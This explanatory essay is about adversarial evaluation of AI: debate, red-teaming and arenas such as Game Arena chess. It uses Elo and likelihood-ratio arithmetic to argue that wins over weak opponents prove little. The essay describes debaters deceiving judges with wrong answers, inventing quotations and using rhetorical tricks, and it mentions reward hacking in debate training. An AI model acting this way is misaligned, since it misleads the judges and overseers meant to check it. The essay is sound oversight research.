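# Why Beating a Weak Opponent Says Little About Truth in Adversarial Evaluation

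## Debate, red-teaming and model arenas as contests

Adversarial evaluation tests a claim or a system by having an opponent try to defeat it. Three forms are common in artificial intelligence. In a debate, two AI models argue before a judge about the answer to a question. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to make it misbehave. In a model arena, two models compete, and a person's vote or the rules of a game decide which did better. Researchers, developers and buyers draw conclusions from who wins, but how well a win supports those conclusions depends a good deal on how strong the opponent was.

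A chess tournament held in August 2025 by Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, shows the difficulty. Eight general-purpose language models played, and OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Grok 4 kept losing its queen. Elon Musk had said before the final that his company, xAI, "spent almost no effort on chess", according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, who was commentating, put Grok 4 at about 800 on the chess rating scale, slightly above a beginner, and o3 at about 1200, an ordinary hobby player, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*. Specialised chess programs need an estimated 3000 to enter their own top championship.

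o3 won the tournament unbeaten but played like a decent amateur. Its 4–0 score against Grok 4 is good evidence that it played better chess than Grok 4, but much weaker evidence that it played well, because plenty of weak players would also beat an opponent who gives away queens.

### The three formats

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's error pass.

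"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to contest, not a full list of considerations. The debaters may also see far more than the judge does, such as an enormous image or the whole internet. They then reveal small pieces of it as they argue, and the scheme works only if they cannot fake those pieces.

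An observer may conclude from a debate's verdict that the winning answer is true. A developer may instead use many verdicts to train a model, then skip the debate and take the trained model's opening answer. Both uses depend on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. They add that the single line of argument in a transcript is evidence about all the arguments left unspoken only if strong debaters chose it.

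The two-move version makes the reason for that condition plain. Call the debaters Alice and Bob, and write H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge, having seen question q, Alice's argument x and Bob's reply y, sides with Alice. Under perfect play Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, when some argument x survives every possible reply y. Nobody can run through every reply, so Bob stands in for the "every". If he always finds a winning reply where one exists, his defeat means that there was none. If he often misses it, his defeat means only that the reply he happened to give did not work.

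Red-teaming takes its name from American war games, in which red teams played the enemy against blue teams, and it came to AI through cybersecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes how an AI exercise may run. The organisers tell testers what the model is not supposed to do. The testers write prompts, read the replies, change tactics and try again, while the model typically stays the same. Somebody then has to decide which replies count as failures, and the field has no settled definition of what it means to "break" a model.

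The useful record from a red team is a list of the prompts that worked and the replies they drew, which can prove that a weakness exists. People often read an empty list as an assurance of safety, but it doesn't prove that there are no weaknesses.

A model arena compares models without needing an attacker. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website where anyone can enter any prompt (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling a tie, or choosing "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once visitors know the names do not count towards the ranking.

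In a model arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, and there is no answer key. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a public log of 1.8 million of these battles. The log includes the two models, the vote, a scrambled voter identifier, the time, the prompt's language and the length of the texts, but not the texts themselves. The organisers convert votes into ratings and list a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Companies then advertise the rank. When Microsoft's image generator reached second place in August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) presented the result as firmly establishing the product ahead of leading models from Meta, Google and xAI.

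Game Arena, the Kaggle platform behind the chess tournament, decides winners by the rules of a game instead of by votes. In its chess benchmark, every pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, and a model loses if four attempts in a row fail to produce a legal move (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). Fixed exams become too easy as models improve, but a contest avoids this problem because the opponents improve too. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes games as a setting where "difficulty scales with the level of competition". This also means that a contest against weak opponents is an easy test.

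### What people take a win to show

In debates and voting arenas, unlike in chess, a win shows little more than that the judge found one side more persuasive. That result comes from one judge and one exchange, and the judge may know less than either contestant.

A bolder reading of a contest result is that one system is better than the other. Arena ratings and chess results are meant to show this, and with enough contests they can support it. But the better system may still not be good. Chen and colleagues model an arena voter who perceives the answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and who has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If both qualities fall below r, the voter presses "both are bad"; otherwise the voter picks the better answer. The threshold is an absolute standard, while the choice between A and B depends only on which quality is higher. In the battles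 that Chen and colleagues analysed, voters pressed "both are bad" about 17% of the time.

Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can guess that the winner is the stronger player, even though the amateur could not evaluate the moves. In a debate, the judge wants to know which answer is right, which is a fact about the world and not about the debaters. A win supports an answer only to the extent that being right helps a debater win, and a skilled debater can win with the wrong answer.

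Safety is the most demanding of the four conclusions. Calling a system safe predicts how it will behave with everyone who will ever use or attack it, including people with more time, more skill or stranger ideas than the testers had. CSET recommends treating red-team results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, which is a much weaker conclusion than most readers want from a clean result.

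### Weak and badly specified opponents

A weak opponent has too little skill, effort or information to win even when the claim is false or the system is flawed. An expert attacker with only ten minutes is a weak opponent, and so is a brilliant debater who has not read the relevant document.

An opponent is badly specified if it doesn't represent the opponent that the conclusion is about, though it can still be very skilled. CSET warns, for example, that testers may not represent the group they stand in for, whether ordinary users or highly skilled malicious actors. The examples below are hypothetical.

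| Contest | Weak opponent | Badly specified opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A small model argues against a much larger one and misses the flaw in its answer | An able model argues the wrong answer because a researcher assigned it, when the worry is about a model that deceives for ends of its own |
| Red-teaming | Volunteers with no experience of attacking models spend one afternoon on the task | A program replays a fixed list of old attacks, when the worry is about attackers who study the new defences |
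| Model arena | A new model beats one so old that nearly every current model beats it | A new model beats a strong general chatbot, when a hospital wants to know whether it beats the specialised system already on its wards |

An opponent can be both weak and badly specified, but the two faults need different fixes. More time, training or information will strengthen a weak opponent, but may only make a badly specified one better at the wrong task. An outsider can spot a weak opponent from its long losing record, but can't spot a badly specified one from scores alone, because that requires comparing the opponent with the conclusion drawn from the contest, which the scores don't record.

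### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Ratings put a number on the difference in strength between two contestants. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system that chess players use. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 64% when A leads by 100 points, and 91% when A leads by 400. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so an 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1. If games can end in a draw, the formula gives an expected score instead of a win probability, counting a draw as half a win.

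Carlsen's guesses put o3 400 rating points above Grok 4, which implies a 91% chance of winning each game if draws are ignored. At that rate, o3 would win four in a row about 68% of the time, so the 4–0 score was unsurprising. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reported that the organisers also ran more than 40 games for each pairing off camera, and estimated human-equivalent strength at 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. That smaller gap implies an 84% chance per game and a 4–0 sweep about half the time.

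The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the statistical model behind arena scores. It gives each contestant a strength, written ξ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is Elo's curve in other units. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. An Elo system adjusts two players' ratings after each game, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once to find the strengths that make them most probable. Chatbot Arena started with Elo and switched because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, the Bradley–Terry coefficients are better for statistical estimation. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) fits one such model across ten games, balanced so that the games with the most matches cannot dominate the ranking.

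A plain win rate treats every win alike, as Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), so it overrates a model that has faced weak opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this but assumes, among other things, that results are transitive. If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. Real contests sometimes violate this assumption.

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings. Microsoft's image model gained 79 points over its predecessor, so it is predicted to win about 61% of votes between the two, however good or bad they both are. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set it at the lowest-rated model in the pool. On that scale o3 scored 1009, compared with Carlsen's figure of 1200 and the organisers' earlier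 figure of 1686.

A rating scale must be tied to an outside reference to show how good a model is, rather than just how it ranks. Game Arena does this approximately by playing its models against the chess engine Stockfish at several skill settings. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) compares models with people on the scale of the chess site Lichess. It estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster and 2697 for the paper's own small chess-trained model. General-purpose models have clearly improved since Grok 4 kept losing its queens, but the Elo formula still gives the median grandmaster an expected score of about 95% against Gemini-3.1-Pro.

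### The likelihood ratio

Ratings predict a contest's result from the contestants' strengths. The likelihood ratio lets us reason in the opposite direction, from the result to a belief. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a job applicant asks a friend to check a letter for spelling mistakes, and the friend finds none. A careful friend will always find nothing in a clean letter, and will miss the mistakes in a faulty one perhaps 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If the applicant had thought a mistake as likely as not, the odds are now 20 to 1 that the letter is clean, a probability of 95%. If the friend skims instead, and would miss a mistake 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the applicant's confidence should rise only from 50% to 56%. Both friends report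 the same thing, but their checks differ in discrimination, meaning how differently a test turns out when the claim is true and when it is false.

The chess final's likelihood ratio depends on which hypotheses are being compared. If we use Carlsen's figures and ignore draws again, a player 400 points stronger than Grok 4 wins 4–0 about 68% of the time, and a player of equal strength does so one time in sixteen. The score therefore favours "o3 is 400 points stronger" over "the two are equal" by about 11 to 1. But it favours "o3 is a grandmaster rated 2700" over "o3 is a hobby player rated 1200" by only about 1.5 to 1, because the grandmaster would beat Grok 4 by 4–0 practically every time and the hobby player would do so 68% of the time.

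## How a skill gap changes what a win proves

The same calculation works for a debate. The hypotheses are now that the winner's answer is right or that it is wrong, and the result depends on how much more skilled one debater is and how much being right helps a debater win.

Suppose debater A is s rating points stronger than debater B, whichever side each argues. This is the skill gap. Suppose also that arguing the correct answer adds t points to either debater's rating, the truth advantage. If A has the correct answer, A leads B by s + t points. If B has it, A leads by only s − t. Write σ(x) for the chance of winning that the Elo formula gives to a debater with a lead of x points. The likelihood ratio of a win by A is then

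σ(s + t) / σ(s − t)

Debate researchers use ratings of this form. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave each AI debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. They predicted results from the difference between one debater's correct-answer rating and its opponent's incorrect-answer rating. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this form, with t set at 100 and the judge starting at even odds.

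| Skill gap s | A wins if right | A wins if wrong | Ratio for a win by A | Belief in A's answer after A wins | Belief in B's answer after B wins | How often the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 1.78 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 400 | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% | 74% | 55% |
| 800 | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 50% | 76% | 51% |

### Expected wins and upsets

When two debaters are equally skilled, the winner is right 64% of the time, so the judge should be 64% confident that the winner is right. With a skill gap of 400 points, the stronger debater, A, wins 95% of debates when right and 85% when wrong, so a win raises the judge's confidence that A is right only from 50% to 53%. At 800 points, A nearly always wins either way, and a win raises that confidence by less than half a percentage point.

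An upset is much better evidence. From 400 points behind, B wins 15% of debates when arguing for the right answer but only 5% when arguing for the wrong one. The ratio of these win rates, 2.84 before rounding, raises belief in B's answer to 74%. However far behind B starts, the ratio cannot exceed 10^(2t/400). When t is 100, this limit is about 3.16, which corresponds to a belief of 76%.

Upsets are also too rare to improve a judge's overall accuracy much. They happen in about one in ten debates when the skill gap is 400 points and in little more than 1% when it is 800. A judge who always believes the winner is therefore right 55% of the time at 400 points and 51% at 800, barely better than chance.

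The arithmetic is the same when the critic is the stronger side. A critic 800 points better than a claim's defender will beat the claim 99% of the time if it is false and 98% of the time if it is true. A claim that survives deserves more belief, but almost none will, so this critic is as useless a test as one who never beats any claim.

Skill here means anything that helps a debater equally on either side, including tricks of presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a device such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 human judges, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points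 towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is worth about 60 rating points when debaters are almost evenly matched.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point estimate applies only to rhetorical devices that had shown some promise. Even so, 60 points is more than half the truth advantage in the constructed example.

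### Correcting for a known gap

A judge who knows the skill gap can discount the favourite's win and report 53% confidence instead of 64%. This corrects the judge's overconfidence but doesn't help the judge pick the right answer more often, because the contest produced little information about the answer and no adjustment can add any.

Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue a question twice, swapping sides, so that neither debater would look better just for having the easier answer to defend. A judge could use the same design to look for the truth. If one answer wins both debates, both A and B have won with it, and the skill gap cancels out. In the example, the likelihood ratio for that answer is 3.16 at any value of s, if the two debates are independent.

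When two debaters argue a question twice, swapping sides in between, a large skill gap makes it rare for the same answer to win both debates. This happens 54% of the time between equals, 19% of the time at a gap of 400 Elo points, and 2% of the time at 800. Otherwise the same debater wins twice, and the judge learns nothing about which answer is right. Swapping sides removes the stronger debater's unfair advantage, but it doesn't make a lopsided match informative. Giving the weaker debater more time or better information before the debate can make it more informative, because it reduces the skill gap.

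The skill gap is also hard to know because it depends on the judge. In one pairing in Khan and colleagues' tournament, Claude 2.1, revising its arguments with help from a critic model, debated an unaided GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, Claude won 86.5% of the debates, averaged over both sides, which implies a gap of about 320 rating points. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, Claude won 70.5%, which implies a gap of about 150. A gap measured with one judge may therefore give the wrong discount for wins decided by another.

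### When the stronger side is more likely to be right

The example holds the truth advantage t fixed, but better debaters may gain more from being right. Khan and colleagues found that they did, while *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reported no clear trend. If t grows as both debaters improve together, the result becomes more informative. With a truth advantage of 200 points between two equally skilled debaters, the one arguing for the right answer would win 76% of the time.

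It takes a far larger truth advantage to make up for a skill gap between the debaters. At a skill gap of s = 400, the truth advantage t would have to be about 360 for the favourite's win to be as good evidence as a win between equals with t = 100. Because t is the average of the two debaters' truth advantages, A's would have to be about 620 if B's stayed at 100.

Experimenters usually assign the answers, but in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues the debaters state their own. A stronger debater who is also better informed might then choose the true answer more often. If the stronger debater does so 80% of the time, the judge should be 80% confident in that debater's answer before anyone has argued. With a gap of 400 points and t still at 100, a win by the stronger debater raises this to 82%, and a loss lowers it to 59%.

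Even when the stronger debater loses, it is more likely to be right than wrong. A judge who follows the winner is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than one who ignores the debate and sides with the stronger debater. In this case, the judge has reason to believe the stronger debater because of how it chose its answer, not because it won. That reason would no longer hold if the debater chose its answers to deceive.

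*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some support to the idea that choosing sides matters. On subjective questions, models persuaded judges more when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. Because those beliefs can be false, this supports an advantage for arguing what one believes more directly than an advantage for arguing what is true. In pairwise comparisons, however, arguments that went against the models' beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality.

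### Many weak opponents

A weak test can give strong evidence if it is repeated, because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply. To reach odds of 10 to 1 that A's answer is right, A needs 4 straight wins against equal opponents, 22 against opponents 400 points weaker, or 192 against opponents 800 points weaker. At the 400-point gap, one loss cancels the evidence from more than nine wins.

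A long enough record could distinguish a debater who wins 95% of the time from one who wins 85%, but the judge must still know the skill gap to interpret that record. A debater who is 300 points stronger and right would be expected to win 91% of the time, but so would one who is 500 points stronger and wrong. The problem is worse at high win rates, where a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the rating.

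AI systems whose mistakes are independent are hard to find. Ten copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, in which case beating all ten proves little more than beating one. The available evidence is about judges rather than opponents, but the same concern applies. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well juries of small language models could judge whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

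*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant gain in accuracy from adding AI judges. But weighted voting helped groups of people, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Choosing opponents with different weaknesses should help more than adding copies of the same one, though an evaluator can't always identify those weaknesses in advance.

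### Debaters who argue badly

Much of the theory of debate avoids the skill gap by assuming perfect play. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measured a debate design by the error that remains when both debaters play optimally. In their simplest model, each argument reveals one true fact. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each side has N turns, the debate reaches the truth because either debater alone can reveal every relevant fact.

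An honest debater who overlooks some of those facts loses this guarantee, and even capable people can overlook them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran debates between humans, many of them from a university debating team, for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In 46% of the cases where the judge chose wrongly, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

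Kovařík and Carey discuss imperfect debaters only briefly, as a limitation of their model. They expect new kinds of fallacious argument to appear, and stronger debaters to win even when the situation favours the weaker side. They also expect that a losing debater will sometimes complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome more variable, as human Go players do. To study unequal skill, they suggest running the same debating algorithm on both sides with different amounts of computation.

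Deliberate complication matters most for upsets. An upset is strong evidence only because a weak debater with the wrong answer so seldom wins, and a little extra luck makes such wins more common. In the earlier example of a 400-point gap, if B can turn one debate in five into a coin toss regardless of the truth, B wins 22% of the time when right and 14% when wrong. The ratio of these win rates drops from 2.84 to 1.55, and confidence in B's answer after an upset falls from 74% to 61%. A judge should check how an underdog won before treating the upset as strong evidence for the underdog's answer.

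Better play does not always favour the truth. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which the honest side has more to prove. Suppose an answer is correct only if ten independent facts all hold, and the judge at first thinks each is as likely as not. All ten do hold, but each debater has only eight turns. The honest debater reveals eight of the facts, while the opponent raises only irrelevant ones. Because two facts remain unknown, the judge puts the chance that all ten hold at one in four and sides with the wrong answer. The truth advantage is negative here, meaning the honest debater is at a disadvantage. Matching the debaters in skill makes the debate fair to them, but it does not make the debate a good test of the answer.

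### Unequal advocates in court

Trials raise the same problem. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) models success in a lawsuit as depending on the true degree of fault and on each side's effort. Hirshleifer and Osborne conclude that whether the outcomes are just depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault, much as the value of a debate depends on s and t. Litigants choose how much effort to make, though, so a gap between them can arise from money as well as talent.

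An advocate's effect is usually hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other, so a lawyer with a good record may just take strong cases. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) avoided this problem by using a Philadelphia rule that sent every fifth poor murder defendant to the public defender's office and the rest to private lawyers appointed by judges. The public defenders worked in pairs and had investigators to help them.

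Anderson and Heaton compared murder defendants in Philadelphia, where a rule assigned one in five cases to public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. The public defenders' clients had a 19% lower murder conviction rate and a 62% lower probability of a life sentence, but there was no difference in the total number of charges on which defendants were found guilty. Because the rule took no account of guilt, Anderson and Heaton treat the lawyer's effect as noise in the verdict. The figures can't show which verdicts were mistaken, because a better defence may free a guilty client as well as an innocent one. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies, which lacked random assignment, the estimated effect was far smaller. A comparison that lets advocates choose their cases can therefore hide a large skill gap.

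American law does not require equal advocates. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Cronic* (1984), the defendant was charged with a fraud involving more than $9.4 million in cheques. The government had investigated for over four and a half years, but the trial court appointed a young property lawyer who had never taken part in a jury trial and gave him 25 days to prepare. The jury convicted the defendant on 11 of 13 counts, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because of these circumstances, without looking for particular mistakes by the lawyer.

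The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It quoted Lord Eldon's view that truth is "best discovered by powerful statements on both sides of the question", but held that the circumstances alone did not prove that the adversarial process had broken down, so the defendant would have to point to specific errors. The Constitution requires "meaningful adversarial testing", and a trial can provide that without what an earlier judge called "a near match in skills".

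This is a minimum standard for the defence, and a verdict that meets it may still depend heavily on which side had the better advocate. Criminal trials also protect the defendant through the burden of proof, which works like a handicap on the prosecution because it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not just argue better than the defence. A debate judge who picks the more persuasive side imposes no such handicap on the stronger debater.

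## What debate experiments find when the sides are unequal

Most experiments on AI debate involve a strong model and a weak one, but the weak one may be a debater, a critic or the judge. A patient judging whether to have an operation could face any of these cases. If a surgeon argues for the operation and a first-year medical student argues against it, the debaters are mismatched, which is the skill gap described above. If the surgeon recommends the operation and the patient asks a neighbour to check the reasoning, what matters is whether the critic knows more than the judge, and the neighbour knows no more medicine than the patient. If two surgeons disagree, the debaters are well matched, but both know far more than the patient, who is the judge.

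These mismatches have different effects. When one debater is stronger than the other, the verdict is less informative. A critic usually needs an advantage over the judge, or it will have little to add. Debate was invented for cases where both debaters have an advantage over the judge. A good result under one mismatch is therefore weak evidence about the others, and nearly all the published accuracy figures come from debates between equals.

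### Accuracy when the debaters are equal

In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported a debate tournament that used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story.

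Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters out of four language models. Some debaters drafted up to 32 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. Others revised their drafts after criticism. The researchers rated the debaters using matches between different debaters, known as cross-play, but measured how often the judge was right using self-play, in which each debater argued against a copy of itself.

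When copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other, a model judge picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges picked it 88% of the time. Without a debate to read, the model judge was right 48% of the time and the human judges 60%. In rating points, these results give the debater arguing for the right answer an advantage of about 200 with the model judge and about 350 with the human judges.

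As debaters became more persuasive, the truth advantage grew and the judge became more accurate. Checkable quotations seem to be part of the reason. Stronger debaters quoted the story accurately more often, while weaker ones were more likely to repeat quotations or invent them. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations, leaving only arguments, accuracy fell because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The truth advantage therefore depends on checkable evidence as well as on the debaters' skill.

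The researchers also showed human judges some debates between weaker models. The judges were less accurate when copies of Claude 2.1 or copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo argued against each other than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo. Both sides were weaker in this experiment, so it can't show what happens when only one is. The accuracy results support replacing both debaters with more persuasive ones, a condition that is easy to miss in the paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Replacing only one would open a skill gap, which could make the judge less accurate.

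Later studies kept the same design, with equally matched debaters. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines judge accuracy as accuracy in a debate between two identical copies of a debater. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a judge became more accurate as training made the debaters more skilled, although training never rewarded them for the judge's accuracy. This is encouraging evidence about debate between equals, but it doesn't test the effect of a skill gap.

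### What the uneven matches reveal

In three of the cross-play tournament's 40 pairings, one debater won more than 80% of the time before the GPT-4-Turbo judge. For each pairing, Khan and colleagues published the win rate, averaged over both sides of every question, but not the judge's accuracy. The win rate is still enough to calculate an upper limit on that accuracy.

In the most uneven pairing, described earlier, Claude 2.1 won 86.5% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the two had debated 100 questions, each twice with the sides swapped, Claude would have won 173 of the 200 debates. It would have had the right answer in only 100, so it would have won at least 73 while arguing for the wrong answer. The judge would have been wrong in those 73 debates, and so right in at most 127 of the 200, or 63.5%.

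GPT-4-Turbo won 81.9% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so by the same calculation the judge in that match was right at most 68% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the stronger debater never lost when it was right. If the truth advantage in Claude's match was 200 points, the judge was right only about 60% of the time.

The skill gap may not explain the whole difference between this 60% and the 76% from self-play. The self-play figure comes from two stronger debaters and a different set of questions, and the judge might have been just as inaccurate with two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Still, the 60% ceiling means that a judge can be wrong in more than a third of debates even when one debater is good at persuading it.

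The tournament matched debaters with similar records, as many chess tournaments do. This ranks players efficiently, but it produced few of the uneven matches that would show how a large skill gap affects the judge.

### Mistakes by the honest side

Debates that judges got wrong also provide evidence about skill gaps. In Khan and colleagues' main test, human judges chose the wrong answer 12% of the time, and the researchers read all of those debates. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had failed to respond properly to its opponent. A debate could have more than one fault, and inattentive judges contributed to 25% of the errors.

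In the debates between people described earlier, Michael and colleagues also traced many of the judges' errors to the honest side. Judges sometimes contributed by stopping too soon. In 33% of the errors, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning.

Both analyses suggest that judges make errors when the honest side argues badly. But both covered only errors, so they can't show how often an honest debater argued badly and won anyway. A missed quotation is also easier to notice once the right answer is known. Weak arguments from honest debaters clearly account for some of the errors, but we can't calculate from these percentages how much accuracy would improve if those debaters argued better.

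Two debaters can also be evenly matched but both weak. When Michael and colleagues used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for one answer. When they used GPT-4 instead, debate did no better than consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts may not have drawn out its ability. An even match prevents one debater from winning on skill alone, but it doesn't ensure that either will find the evidence the judge needs.

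A weak dishonest debater makes debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when instructed not to. If a model always conceded when assigned a wrong answer, the judge would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore tuned their prompts to make debaters more persuasive rather than to make the judge more accurate, because tuning for accuracy would have rewarded more frequent concessions.

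A concession is good evidence against a debater's answer if the debater concedes only when that answer is wrong. But the models probably conceded because their earlier training had encouraged honesty, and the worry is about models that are willing to deceive. A debater that gives up when it has to defend a falsehood is a poor stand-in for such a model. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models tended to be honest and that debate may not suit deceptive ones.

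### A critic that knows no more than the judge

In many proposed uses of debate, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. In this setup, how much stronger the critic is than the judge matters more than how strong it is relative to the proposer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. The critic could also agree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer and no critic replied.

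The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much the judge's score changed when a critic joined.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Change in judge's score |
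|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The critic helped in three pairings, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes in the other two pairings were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit came from catching incorrect answers. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of incorrect answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

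A critic's lead over its judge in general ability did not predict whether it would help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more programming problems than its judge but made no difference, while Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by less than 9 points and helped a good deal. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

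A critic that is no better than the judge at discrimination, the ability to tell answers apart, can still be useful in principle. If the two tend to make different mistakes, a judge who checks the critic's objections could catch errors it would have missed alone.

In the unsuccessful pairings, by contrast, the rate at which judges checked claims fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the debate, and they treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. A weak critic may therefore make a judge less careful as well as fail to inform it.

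With only five pairings, these conditions are a well-supported hypothesis, not an established rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't separate the effect of a critic with little to offer from that of a judge that doesn't check. Each pairing also used the same model as proposer and critic, so we don't know how well a judge would do with a critic stronger than itself but much weaker than the proposer. This is likely to happen when a company uses an older model to criticise its newest one.

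In these experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* similarly reports that judges were just as accurate after one round, when neither debater could reply to the other, as after two. More rounds may not help a weak critic because, if it missed the flaw in an answer the first time, it may miss it again.

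### A critic that wins almost every time

A critic can also be too good at persuading the judge. This matters most when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model will learn whatever wins them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with competition-style mathematics questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

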